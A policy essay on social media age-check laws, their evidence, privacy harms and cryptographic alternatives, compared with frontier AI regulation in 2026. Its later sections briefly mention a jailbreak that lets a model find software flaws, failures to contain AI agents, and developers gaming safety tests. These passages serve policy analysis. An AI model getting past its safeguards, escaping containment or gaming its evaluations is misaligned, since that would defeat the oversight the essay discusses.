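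In June the government proposed to double the maximum penalty to A$99 million. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, reports that the bill would also let eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) adds that the power to demand documents would extend to age-check firms and app stores. Inserra predicted this kind of tightening where people evade age checks, though the government has put the pressure on companies rather than children.

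Australia's highest court, the High Court, could still overturn the law. In November it heard challenges from Reddit and a rights group called the Digital Freedom Project. The group argues that the law violates the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

### Does social media harm adolescents?

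Even a perfectly enforced age limit would improve children's mental health only if social media was harming it. Researchers agree that some experiences on social media, such as bullying and sexual exploitation, hurt children. They disagree about whether ordinary use has caused much of the increase in teenage depression and anxiety in several countries since about 2012.

Surveys usually find that heavier users of social media are slightly less happy. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. That figure covers all digital technology, and the link is stronger for girls and for social media. Nor do such correlations show which causes which, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time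 online.

One natural experiment avoids this problem. Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, which they estimated was roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. This is good evidence of a causal effect, but the study covered only college students and an early Facebook without today's algorithmic video feeds.

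Researchers have also paid people to stop using social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, and their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to about the 54th percentile. In 2025, Allcott and colleagues reported a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 election, that found gains of 0.06 standard deviations for leaving Facebook and 0.04 for leaving Instagram. The Instagram gain seemed to come mainly from women under 25, the participants most like the teenage girls lawmakers worry about.

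Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health?* and found that the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that many of these experiments lasted a week or less, so they may have measured the discomfort of quitting, and that the longer ones tended to show a benefit.

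Haidt is the best-known supporter of an age limit of 16, which he proposed in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that experiments on individuals miss the main harm, because social media changes how a whole age group spends its time. A girl who quits alone loses touch with friends who are still online, but if they all quit, they might see each other more. Children who complied with Australia's law give his argument some support. They told Bursztyn and colleagues that they had more quality time with family and friends and felt less need to check their phones, but were also more bored and found it harder to keep up with friends.

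Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in Nature in 2024 that the evidence doesn't support Haidt's claim of an epidemic caused by social media. In her view, young people who already have mental health problems tend to use it more, or differently. In its 2023 report *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, a committee of the US National Academies also concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. The committee found that social media could harm some young people and help others, such as those who find support there that they don't get at home.

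On this evidence, ordinary social media use probably does a little harm on average, though it harms some teenagers more and benefits others. But most of the good experiments studied adults, and none removed social media from a whole community of 13-year-olds. Haidt's claim about group effects is therefore largely untested, though plausible. Australia's minimum age could test it, but only if enough children leave social media.

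Too few children have left social media so far for the evaluation to detect an effect of the expected size. Suppose leaving improves a child's wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, as leaving Facebook did for adults. If all 13 in 100 children who gave up their accounts gained that much, the average for all children would rise by 0.13 × 0.09, or about 0.012. The smallest difference in average scores that eSafety reported as significant was 0.09, more than seven times as large. Its finding of no change in wellbeing therefore doesn't show that social media is harmless or that an effective age limit would fail to help.

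Later rounds may reveal more. eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* describes plans to follow the families for more than two years, track some children's smartphone use, and link the surveys to education and health records. According to the first report, researchers will also compare children who keep their accounts with those who lose them. That comparison will need care, because children who stay off the platforms may have stricter parents or fewer friends online, and either could affect their wellbeing. Comparing teenagers just below and just above 16 would avoid much of this problem, since a few months of age should make little other difference. It would still miss the children the law may affect most, those now aged 8 or 9 who might never open an account at 12. Researchers will have to wait several years to study them.

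## What new harms do age checks create, and can better technology prevent them?

Age checks have so far brought children small or uncertain benefits, so it matters how much they harm everyone who has to go through them. Some harms have already happened, such as the theft of users' ID photographs, while others, such as a government using the checks for censorship, are predictions. Cryptographers can now prevent one of the main harms, the loss of anonymity, at least in theory, but they can do much less for people without ID.

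### Stolen identity documents

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that an intruder had broken into the systems of an outside customer-service company and may have obtained photographs of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users. According to Techdirt's *438 Experts Said Age Verification Is Dangerous*, these users had appealed mistakes about their age, so the breach affected people whose age a lighter check had already gotten wrong.

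Critics often mention the Tea app alongside Discord, but Tea checked whether users were women, not how old they were. The app let women share warnings about men they had dated, and it asked new users for a selfie and, at one time, an ID. In July 2025 intruders took about 72,000 images, including roughly 13,000 selfies or ID photographs submitted for verification. Tea had promised in its privacy policy to delete verification selfies promptly. The case is good evidence that companies keep sensitive images they have said they will delete, but an age-check law did not cause the breach.

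Both totals count exposed images or users, not people who later suffered fraud. Still, a stolen ID photo stays useful to a thief for years, and its owner can't change their face or birth date the way they could a password.

The obvious legal remedy is to ban companies from keeping the data. Liu and Scheffler found that 18 of the 25 states with active laws prohibit keeping personal information after a check is complete, and five prohibit keeping verification data at any time. Virginia's law has no privacy requirement. A ban that begins when the check ends may not help someone whose appeal waits weeks in a support queue. The FTC's policy statement on COPPA also requires prompt deletion. But three advocacy groups told the agency in March 2026 that the statement "sets a weak federal floor for age verification data practices", according to EPIC's *FTC Should Develop Privacy-Protective Age Assurance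 Standards, Leading Orgs Say* (2026).

### Adults who can't prove their age

A 2024 report from the University of Maryland estimated that nearly 2.6 million adult US citizens, a little over 1%, had no government photo ID, and that nearly 21 million had no unexpired driving licence. Many in the larger group could show a passport or state ID card instead, so the number who would fail an ID check falls between these estimates and depends on which documents a service accepts. Both estimates exclude non-citizens.

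A service that estimates age first would shut out few of the adults who lack ID. In a hypothetical service with 10 million adult users, software that wrongly flags 10% of adults as too young would send a million of them for an ID check. If 1% of those had no ID, 10,000 adults would be locked out. The number could be higher because the young adults most often flagged are also less likely to hold a licence.

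Trans people may face both problems for other reasons. Techdirt quotes experts interviewed by The Verge who expect age-estimation software to overestimate the ages of some trans men and underestimate those of some trans women, because it relies partly on brow shape and skin texture. ID checks may then flag a mismatch between a trans person's appearance and the gender on their ID. Kansas made this more likely by invalidating trans residents' licences and requiring new ones with a different gender marker. The experts give good reasons to expect errors, but they were making predictions and did not count how many people were refused.

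### What people lose when they identify themselves

Adults who returned to the social network Bluesky in Mississippi in December 2025 had to give a verification service their name, birth date and address. They then had to supply a photo ID, a credit card or the last four digits of their social security number, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Bluesky Is Back for Mississippi Adults*. These users are no longer anonymous to the verification service, even if Bluesky itself learns only that they are adults.

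How such records might later be used is less certain. A court could order a firm to hand them over, or a thief could publish a list of people who visited a pornography site. Many adults seem to take the risk seriously. Pornhub, which opposes laws like Louisiana's, said its traffic there fell by about 80% after it began checking ages. Some visitors may have left because they were minors or disliked the delay, so the figure can't show how many were protecting their privacy.

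Some age checks directly conflict with German law. Lueks and colleagues explain that the law requires digital services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where this is technically feasible and reasonable. Many age checks require an account, even for services, such as free television streams, that people could otherwise use without one.

### The scientists' letter

In early March 2026, security and privacy researchers published a joint statement on age assurance, which eventually had 438 signatories from 32 countries. They shared the concern about harmful content but wanted governments to pause deployment until scientists agreed on the benefits, the harms and whether the technology could work. They wrote that introducing access control on this scale without that understanding would be "dangerous and socially unacceptable".

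The signatories add to the usual argument about clever teenagers by predicting that adults will make age checks easier to evade. Adults have to pass the checks too, and many will dislike doing so. Since they have money and technical skill, they will create and sell workarounds that children can then use. The signatories cite the trade in fake vaccination certificates during the COVID pandemic as evidence that official credentials don't prevent this. The surge in British VPN use, which surveys attribute mostly to adults, fits their prediction.

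They also warned that users would move to fringe sites with more scams and malware. The American pornography data give this less support, since most of the viewing that moved went to two large, well-known sites. Another warning was that an adult who obtained a child's credential could enter a service reserved for children as a verified minor, whom other users would have more reason to trust.

The signatories' broadest political objection was that a system used to check age can be adapted to check other things, giving whoever controls it influence over who can read what. Their example was an authoritarian government blocking LGBTQ+ material. This is a forecast, but it is technically plausible. Liu and Scheffler, who take no position for or against age checks, also expect lawmakers to start requiring proof of other attributes in a similar way.

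The board of Informatics Europe, an association of computer science departments, raised similar concerns in *IE calls for caution on mandatory age assurance for online services*. It urged policymakers to address the sources of harm instead of the identity of users.

### How to prove an age without revealing a name

A site only needs to know whether a user is old enough, but a passport also shows their name, face and exact birth date. Cryptography can let users prove they are old enough without revealing most of that extra information.

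A simple method uses a hash function, a calculation that is easy to run forwards and practically impossible to reverse. Suppose an issuer, such as a government office, gives a 25-year-old woman a random secret, hashes it 25 times and signs the final result. To show that she is at least 18, her phone hashes the secret seven times and sends the site that value with the signed result. The site hashes the value 18 more times, and if the output matches the signed result, she is old enough. A 40-year-old's phone would hash the secret 22 times first, and the site couldn't tell their ages apart. A 16-year-old's signed result is only 16 steps from the secret, so to pass the check she would have to run the function backwards.

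This hides the exact age but not the person. The signed result is the same at every site, so two sites could recognise the same visitor, and the issuer could name her. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, hides the signature as well. It works like this:

1. The issuer checks the user's birth date once and puts a signed credential on their phone, tied to a secret key that the phone holds.
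2. A site asks for proof that the user is over 18 and sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.
3. The phone computes a proof that it holds a credential with a valid signature from an approved issuer, that the birth date in it is at least 18 years ago, and that it has the matching key. The credential never leaves the phone.
4. The site checks the proof using the issuer's public key and gets a yes or no. It doesn't contact the issuer, which therefore doesn't learn of the visit.

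Random challenges let the site trust a proof without seeing its contents. In the simplest versions, the phone commits to a scrambled version of its calculation, and the site then picks a random part to inspect. No single part reveals anything useful, but a false proof has at most a one-in-two chance of passing each round. After 40 rounds, that chance is at most about one in a trillion. Modern systems compress this exchange into one message.

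Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google showed in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024) that a phone could produce such a proof from a standard mobile ID in about 1.2 seconds. Their method works with a type of signature issuers already use, so governments wouldn't have to replace their systems. Google made the code public in July 2025.

The table compares this with an ordinary ID check and with single-use tokens, which are signed statements that the holder is over 18.

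| Method | What the issuer or checking firm learns | What happens if it compares records with the site |
|---|---|---|
| ID upload | Name, birth date, face and often which site | They can identify the visitor |
| Single-use token | Who received the token | They can match the token to the person |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nothing about the visit | The proof contains nothing to match |

### What the proof doesn't fix

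The proof shows that a phone holds an adult's credential, but it doesn't show who is using the phone. A boy who knows his mother's passcode can pass the check on her phone. He could also forward the site's request to an older brother across town, who approves it on his own phone.

Strong anonymity makes it harder to stop adults from passing age checks for other people. If one adult approves 500 visits for strangers, the site can't tell that the proofs came from the same person. Designers can cap the number of proofs per phone or require a fingerprint each time, but a cap won't stop someone from helping a younger brother.

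People without an ID can't get a digital age credential, and people without a suitable phone have nowhere to keep one. A site can still identify visitors through their accounts, payments or internet addresses. The mathematics also doesn't restrict these proofs to age. The same phone could prove, just as privately, that its owner is a citizen or lives in a particular state, so a legislature that wants to prevent such uses has to ban them.

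### The European app and the device signals

The European Commission published the first version of an age-verification app in July 2025, for Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain to test. A user proves their age once, for example with a passport or national electronic ID, and the app stores credentials that show only that they are over 18. Governments can adapt the app or build it into the digital identity wallets that EU members are due to offer by the end of 2026.

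The 2025 specification relied on single-use tokens, recommended issuing them in batches of 30, and left zero-knowledge proofs for a later version. Different sites couldn't link a user's visits, but an issuer and a site could if they pooled their records.

In April 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the app was technically ready. Within days the security consultant Paul Moore reported that someone with access to a phone's files could delete the app's stored PIN, set a new one and use the owner's age credential. The flaw was in the software around the credential, not in the cryptography. Exploiting it required access to the phone, so a stranger couldn't use it to steal credentials over the internet, but a child who shares a parent's phone might use it to borrow the parent's proof of age.

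The Commission's guidelines for online platforms require more of age checks than privacy. Lueks and colleagues list five criteria: accuracy, reliability under real conditions, robustness against circumvention, non-intrusiveness and non-discrimination. Where several methods work equally well, a platform must choose the least intrusive. A private app that a 14-year-old can easily get past would not meet the criteria, and neither would one that excluded people without a recent phone.

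Apple's and Google's age signals are simpler. Apple's Declared Age Range tool lets an app request a user's age bracket, and a parent can decide whether a child's device shares it. Apple can also tell the app whether someone only declared the age or a payment card or ID supports it. Google's Play Age Signals tool sends age brackets to apps where the law requires it.

Better age signals can require more intrusive checks by the company that provides them. In March 2026 Apple began asking British users to confirm that they were adults, with a credit card or an ID scan among the options. Having one company hold the evidence instead of dozens leaves fewer copies to steal but gives Apple more power. The age bracket sent to apps is also sensitive, because dishonest apps can use it to identify children.

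### Can checks be both private and effective?

The age-check industry's trade association, AVPA (2026), replied on March 3 that the scientists had judged the whole field by its worst designs, in which a central firm collects identity documents, and had ignored systems that confirm someone's age without revealing their identity. It denied that age checks require banning VPNs or that government ID is the only workable method. It also argued that no safety rule achieves perfect compliance, and that society responds to careless bars by improving enforcement, not by abandoning the drinking age.

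The association is right that a partial barrier can be worthwhile and that private designs exist, but several of its answers conflict with one another. It recommends regular rechecks to stop people sharing credentials, and looking for unusual behaviour and inconsistent locations to catch VPN users. Both require a service to watch its users more closely, which private credentials are meant to make difficult.

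Offering several ways to verify age reduces exclusion by helping people who lack a particular document or whom the software misjudges. But the alternative is often an ID upload, and Discord users' ID photographs were exposed through that kind of fallback. A company could offer a zero-knowledge proof to most people and still collect copies of passports from the rest.

Regulators also say that safety and privacy are compatible. Inside Privacy's *Ofcom and ICO Issue Joint Statement on Age Assurance* describes the common expectations that Britain's communications and data protection regulators set out in March 2026 so that companies could meet both their safety and privacy duties. A trial of more than 60 products, commissioned by Australia's government, concluded in 2025 that age assurance could be private and effective. It also found that some firms were building tools, without being asked,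 to let regulators or police retrace individual checks. This is stronger evidence for the scientists' fear than a hypothetical case would be, because the firms were keeping extra data to please a future regulator.

Independent audits would address part of the problem. Biometric Update's *AVPA, academics, advocacy groups trade letters over age assurance tech* reports a proposal for outside testing and certification, limits on data collection, and a separation of roles so that no single company sees both a user's identity and the site they visit. Without such rules, a company has little reason to pay for a system that protects privacy, since users can't easily tell it from one that keeps all their data.

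### Bluesky and other small services

When the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its social media law, HB 1126, in August 2025, Bluesky blocked the whole state. Bluesky said in *Our Response to Mississippi’s Age Assurance Law* (2025) that its small team couldn't spare the resources to build the age checks and parental-consent system the law required. Penalties could reach $10,000 per user. The online journal service Dreamwidth also said it would block the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky’s Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification*.

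EFF cites both withdrawals as evidence that age-check laws entrench large companies. Bluesky, however, objected in Mississippi largely to checking everyone, handling parental consent and tracking which users were children. It was already using an outside firm, Kids Web Services, to check ages in Britain, and it soon did the same in South Dakota and Wyoming, where it could keep the service open to people who hadn't verified their age.

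Bluesky ended its Mississippi block on December 8, 2025, but only for adults who pass an age check. Bluesky's *Our Approach to Age Assurance* (2025) says the company still refuses to build the parental consent system, so it excludes everyone under 18. Mississippi parents therefore cannot give their children permission to use Bluesky, although the law was meant to let parents decide. Bluesky also excludes under-18s in Tennessee and under-16s in Virginia.

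Large platforms instead took the risk of not complying. Mississippi Free Press found in December 2025 that Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and X still had no checks of the kind the law required. Legislators named the law after Walker Montgomery, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after scammers threatened him on Instagram, one of the platforms without the checks. Meta said it was assessing its options while the case went through the courts. It is large enough to wait, and it belongs to NetChoice, which is challenging the law. An appeals court heard the case in February 2026.

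So the law gave large companies an advantage even though they didn't pay to comply. One blocked user told Mississippi Free Press that he went back to Twitter while he looked for a way around the block. Four of the six users it interviewed got back onto Bluesky with a VPN, so Bluesky probably lost less traffic than a complete block would suggest. Six interviews are too few to show how much business moved to its rivals.

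Bluesky has since added checks in more places, including Brazil in May 2026. Texas law puts the main duty to check ages on app stores. But at the end of June, users there began reporting that Bluesky itself was asking for a credit card, an ID scan or part of a social security number, McGrady (2026) writes in *Bluesky Users in Texas Subject to Age Verification*. A small service still ran its own check, although supporters of app-store laws say that a single check can serve every app.

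## Does the comparison hold for rules on AI developers?

The main weakness in comparing age checks with rules on frontier AI is that a rule making a company test a model before release doesn't require anyone to show a passport. The comparison is much closer when a government decides who may use a model, as the US government did in June 2026.

### What the developer rules require

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is a transparency law. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a release from the office of its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, it requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety and security protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations.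 The law covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic later used the same figures in the federal bill that Merchant called a bad joke.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must document its model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) ×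 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's threshold.

In 2026 Anthropic proposed a stricter American law. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the law would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. These companies would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results and undergo independent evaluation. The government could block a model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and fine companies in proportion to their worldwide revenue.

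Congress was considering three major frontier AI bills in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

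| Rule | Main duties | Can the government stop a release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish safety protocols, report serious incidents | No | In force |
| EU AI Act | Documentation; testing and risk reduction for the largest models | Yes | In force |
| Anthropic's proposal | Testing, independent evaluation, risk reports | Yes | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Yes | Bill |
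| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Yes | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing, binding standards, liability | Yes | Discussion draft |

Most of these rules concern the model and the company. The next table compares them with age checks. It separately covers limits on who may use a model, which work very differently.

| | Age checks | Testing and reporting rules | Limits on who may use a model |
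|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Every covered service, on all its users | A few developers | A few developers, on all their users |
| Must users identify themselves? | Often, unless software estimates their age | No | Usually |
| Can people go elsewhere? | Easily | Only if another model is as capable | Only if another model is as capable |
| Is the harm observed or forecast? | Observed, though its causes are disputed | Partly observed for cyberattacks, otherwise mostly forecast | As for testing rules |
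| Can researchers measure success? | Yes, given data from before and after | Only indirectly | They can count who was refused, but not the disasters prevented |

### A few companies, and everyone who uses their products

Anthropic's proposal would cover only the largest AI developers, which are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta, according to The Next Web. Ofcom, by contrast, is trying to police around 20,000 pornography services. A regulator could visit all four or five AI companies, and none is obscure enough to escape notice.

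A rule on AI developers still needs staff who can carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one proposed framework, points out that a release requirement is only as strong as the ability of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to keep up with every new model. But the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration cut a third of the staff at CISA, the cybersecurity agency that shares responsibility for testing models.

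The number of companies covered could also grow without new legislation. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $5 million in six years, and many more companies could afford to cross a fixed computing threshold. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests would exempt most small companies. The EU's threshold has no such test, though the European Commission can change the threshold.

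Rules on AI developers don't require users to do anything, but users can still lose a product. If a regulator blocks a model, nobody can use it, including the many people who would have used it harmlessly. In that respect, a developer rule can restrict the public more than an age check, which most adults can pass. But a developer rule does not create a record of who users are or what they wanted to read.

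### Moving to another model

About a fifth of the time Americans had spent on complying pornography sites moved to sites that ignored the law. AI users can switch too, and the US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how this could weaken a control on a single model. Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, that could let people use Anthropic's Fable 5 to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in making this claim, but if it was right, almost anyone could still get that ability from another model after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

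Open-weight models are harder to regulate. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still help only at the right chokepoints. A ban on publishing weights would also face legal trouble. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releases could give Chinese developers the advantage in selling competing models.

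But a rule on frontier models can be useful even if an alternative eventually appears. XVideos was already available when Pornhub blocked Texas, whereas a model with a new and dangerous ability has no equivalent at first. If a company withholds such a model and an open-weight model catches up nine months later, the rule has delayed access to the ability by nine months at most. Banks and hospitals could use that time to fix the flaws the model can find. One official told Axios that Fable needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which could take a few weeks.

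Anthropic's proposal also covers dangers that don't depend on users, such as loss of control over autonomous systems and AI that automates its own development. Either could happen inside a company before it releases a model. A rule on internal testing still applies to the developer when a customer switches to another chatbot. The developer could evade the rule by moving its research to a country without one, but that is far harder than installing a VPN.

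The poor results of age checks are a weak reason to expect testing rules to fail. In the United States the checks achieved little partly because half the market ignored them, and in Australia because platforms left many children's accounts active. With frontier AI rules, the greater risk is that the few regulated companies comply fully but a company outside the rules releases something just as dangerous.

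### Forecast harms and measurable results

When legislators wrote age-check laws, they could point to children who had already been harmed, even though researchers disagreed about how much of the harm the technology had caused. For frontier models, the evidence varies by type of danger. There is direct evidence that they can help with cyberattacks: Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. This ability was discovered without a disaster, though finding a flaw doesn't prove that a model could use it to, for example, shut down a hospital.

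The risk of losing control of AI systems has also become less hypothetical. After a series of failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold, managing director for US policy at the legal research group LawAI, said the issues had "moved from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks." Arnold wants mandatory incident reports and investigations. The containment failures show that developers sometimes lose control of a system temporarily, but the claim that such a failure could grow into a catastrophe is still a forecast.

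It is much harder to say whether a rule has prevented a catastrophe. Researchers could compare pornography viewing in 15 states with viewing elsewhere because people watch pornography every day. Suppose instead that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that a law would halve it. Without the law, the chance of ten safe years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With the law, it is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%. A safe decade is likely either way, so a legislature would learn almost nothing from one about whether the law works.

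Regulators would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards, or how quickly a company detects an agent doing something it shouldn't. These are useful, but companies can learn to do well on a test without becoming safer, and some measures record only effort. Counting the safety reports filed under SB 53 is a bit like counting the 4.7 million accounts removed in Australia, which did not show how many children had left social media. Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act acknowledge this problem. According to Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, called the technology "hard to measure" and said that it changes too quickly for legislation. He favours competing independent verifiers, whom the government would hold accountable for real-world outcomes. This approach works better for frequent harms than for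 rare ones, because a careless verifier might go decades without a catastrophe.

### Have AI rules spread?

California's experience suggests that AI rules don't always expand. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it the next month, objecting in part that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. Leicht makes a similar complaint about special chatbots for children. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) traces SB 53 to an independent report by experts the state had asked for guidance. SB 53 kept the duties to publish and report but dropped the power to stop a release.

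This evidence is limited because EFF's warning is about laws already in force, and SB 1047 never took effect. After SB 53, New York enacted its own frontier law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, said in 2026 that transparency was no longer enough. Congress now has bills that would go further than SB 1047 did. But these proposals would mainly add requirements for the same few companies, while age-check laws spread to new kinds of services and so to many more people. The proposals in Congress have also become more favorable to states in one respect. The draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew had a three-year ban on state laws about model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, while none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

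The federal government's actions in 2026 give critics a much better example. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days to test a model before release. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains that the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered", and that the order set no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who would get early access.

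Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both models from all its customers. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group that the administration had approved. OpenAI said it did not think this should become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The administration approved a wider launch in July.

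The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will not treat the next request as voluntary. The centre is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump, but others agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, recalls a prediction made when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme would really be involuntary preapproval. The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it, and in October Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. By December the White House had also given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

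A voluntary programme thus came to look compulsory within weeks, though it is less clear that the programme caused this. The Brennan Center notes that the order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role, and that the department acted before the testing process could have begun. The department used its existing powers over exports. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to stop everyone from using the model, and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. If so, officials expanded the scope of a law meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, which legislators would not have prevented by refusing to pass any AI safety law.

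The government also gave up some of its control. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days for testing, and Trump rejected it as bad for innovation. The restrictions on Anthropic ended on June 30, after 18 days. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. This could mean that the safety measure worked, or that an official got concessions from a company whose main product he had taken off the market.

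Critics of frontier laws say this shows how quickly officials expand any power over releases. Supporters reply that officials behaved arbitrarily because no law specified what to test or let a court check their reasons. Just Security had argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute, but a company that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to comply rather than sue. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. Congress would then be making an improvised power permanent, but it could also attach published standards and a right of appeal.

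### Checking who uses a model

The order against Anthropic worked much like an age-check law. It was aimed at foreign nationals, but a company can't tell a user's nationality from an internet address, so Anthropic would have had to check every user to exclude them. The order arrived late on a Friday afternoon, and the company had no system for such checks, so it shut out everyone, as Pornhub did in most states with age-check laws. Some lawful users lost a tool they needed, and Cyber Security News (2026) reports that more than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hampering their defensive work.

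Companies could prepare for the next such order by collecting proof of nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to assess users' nationality. Such controls would let a company keep serving Americans, but they would also make a nationality rule easier to impose, much as Volokh's gun register makes confiscation easier.

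Some companies have introduced identity checks without a law requiring them. *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says that since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a physical ID before their software can use its advanced models. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name.

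In June 2026 Anthropic announced a privacy policy that lets it ask some users of its chatbot, Claude, for a passport or driving licence and a selfie. A spokesperson said the requirement applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts had been flagged, and let them appeal instead of losing their accounts, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The company's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, gives broader grounds, saying users may have to verify their identity to reach certain capabilities or during routine checks. Persona, which OpenAI uses for age appeals, runs the process.

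Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs such as mobile driving licences, so its users can't prove their age anonymously with zero-knowledge proofs. Even if it did, the purpose of its identity checks would make anonymity difficult. An age check needs only one fact about a person, but a company that bans someone for trying to build malware wants to recognise that person if they come back. Cryptographers could design a credential that blocks a banned user without naming them, but it would have to do more than prove age. Identity checks for dangerous capabilities may therefore be more intrusive than age checks, although they could affect far fewer people if companies required them only for those capabilities.

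Governments have also tried to identify people who rent computing power. In January 2024, under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order a year later. California's SB 1047 had a similar requirement, but only for customers renting enough computing power to train one of the largest models, and the state left it out of SB 53.

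That limit matters because a cloud company can see from its own bills who is renting a huge amount of computing power, whereas it has to assess every customer to find the foreign ones. A leading chip from 2023 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Reaching 10²⁵ operations takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days. No student or hobbyist rents that much, so a rule with this threshold would not affect them. A determined customer could split the work between several cloud companies, and regulators might then want to lower the threshold or make the companies share records. There would be the same pressure to tighten the rule as with VPNs, but it would begin with a few hundred large customers instead of the whole public.

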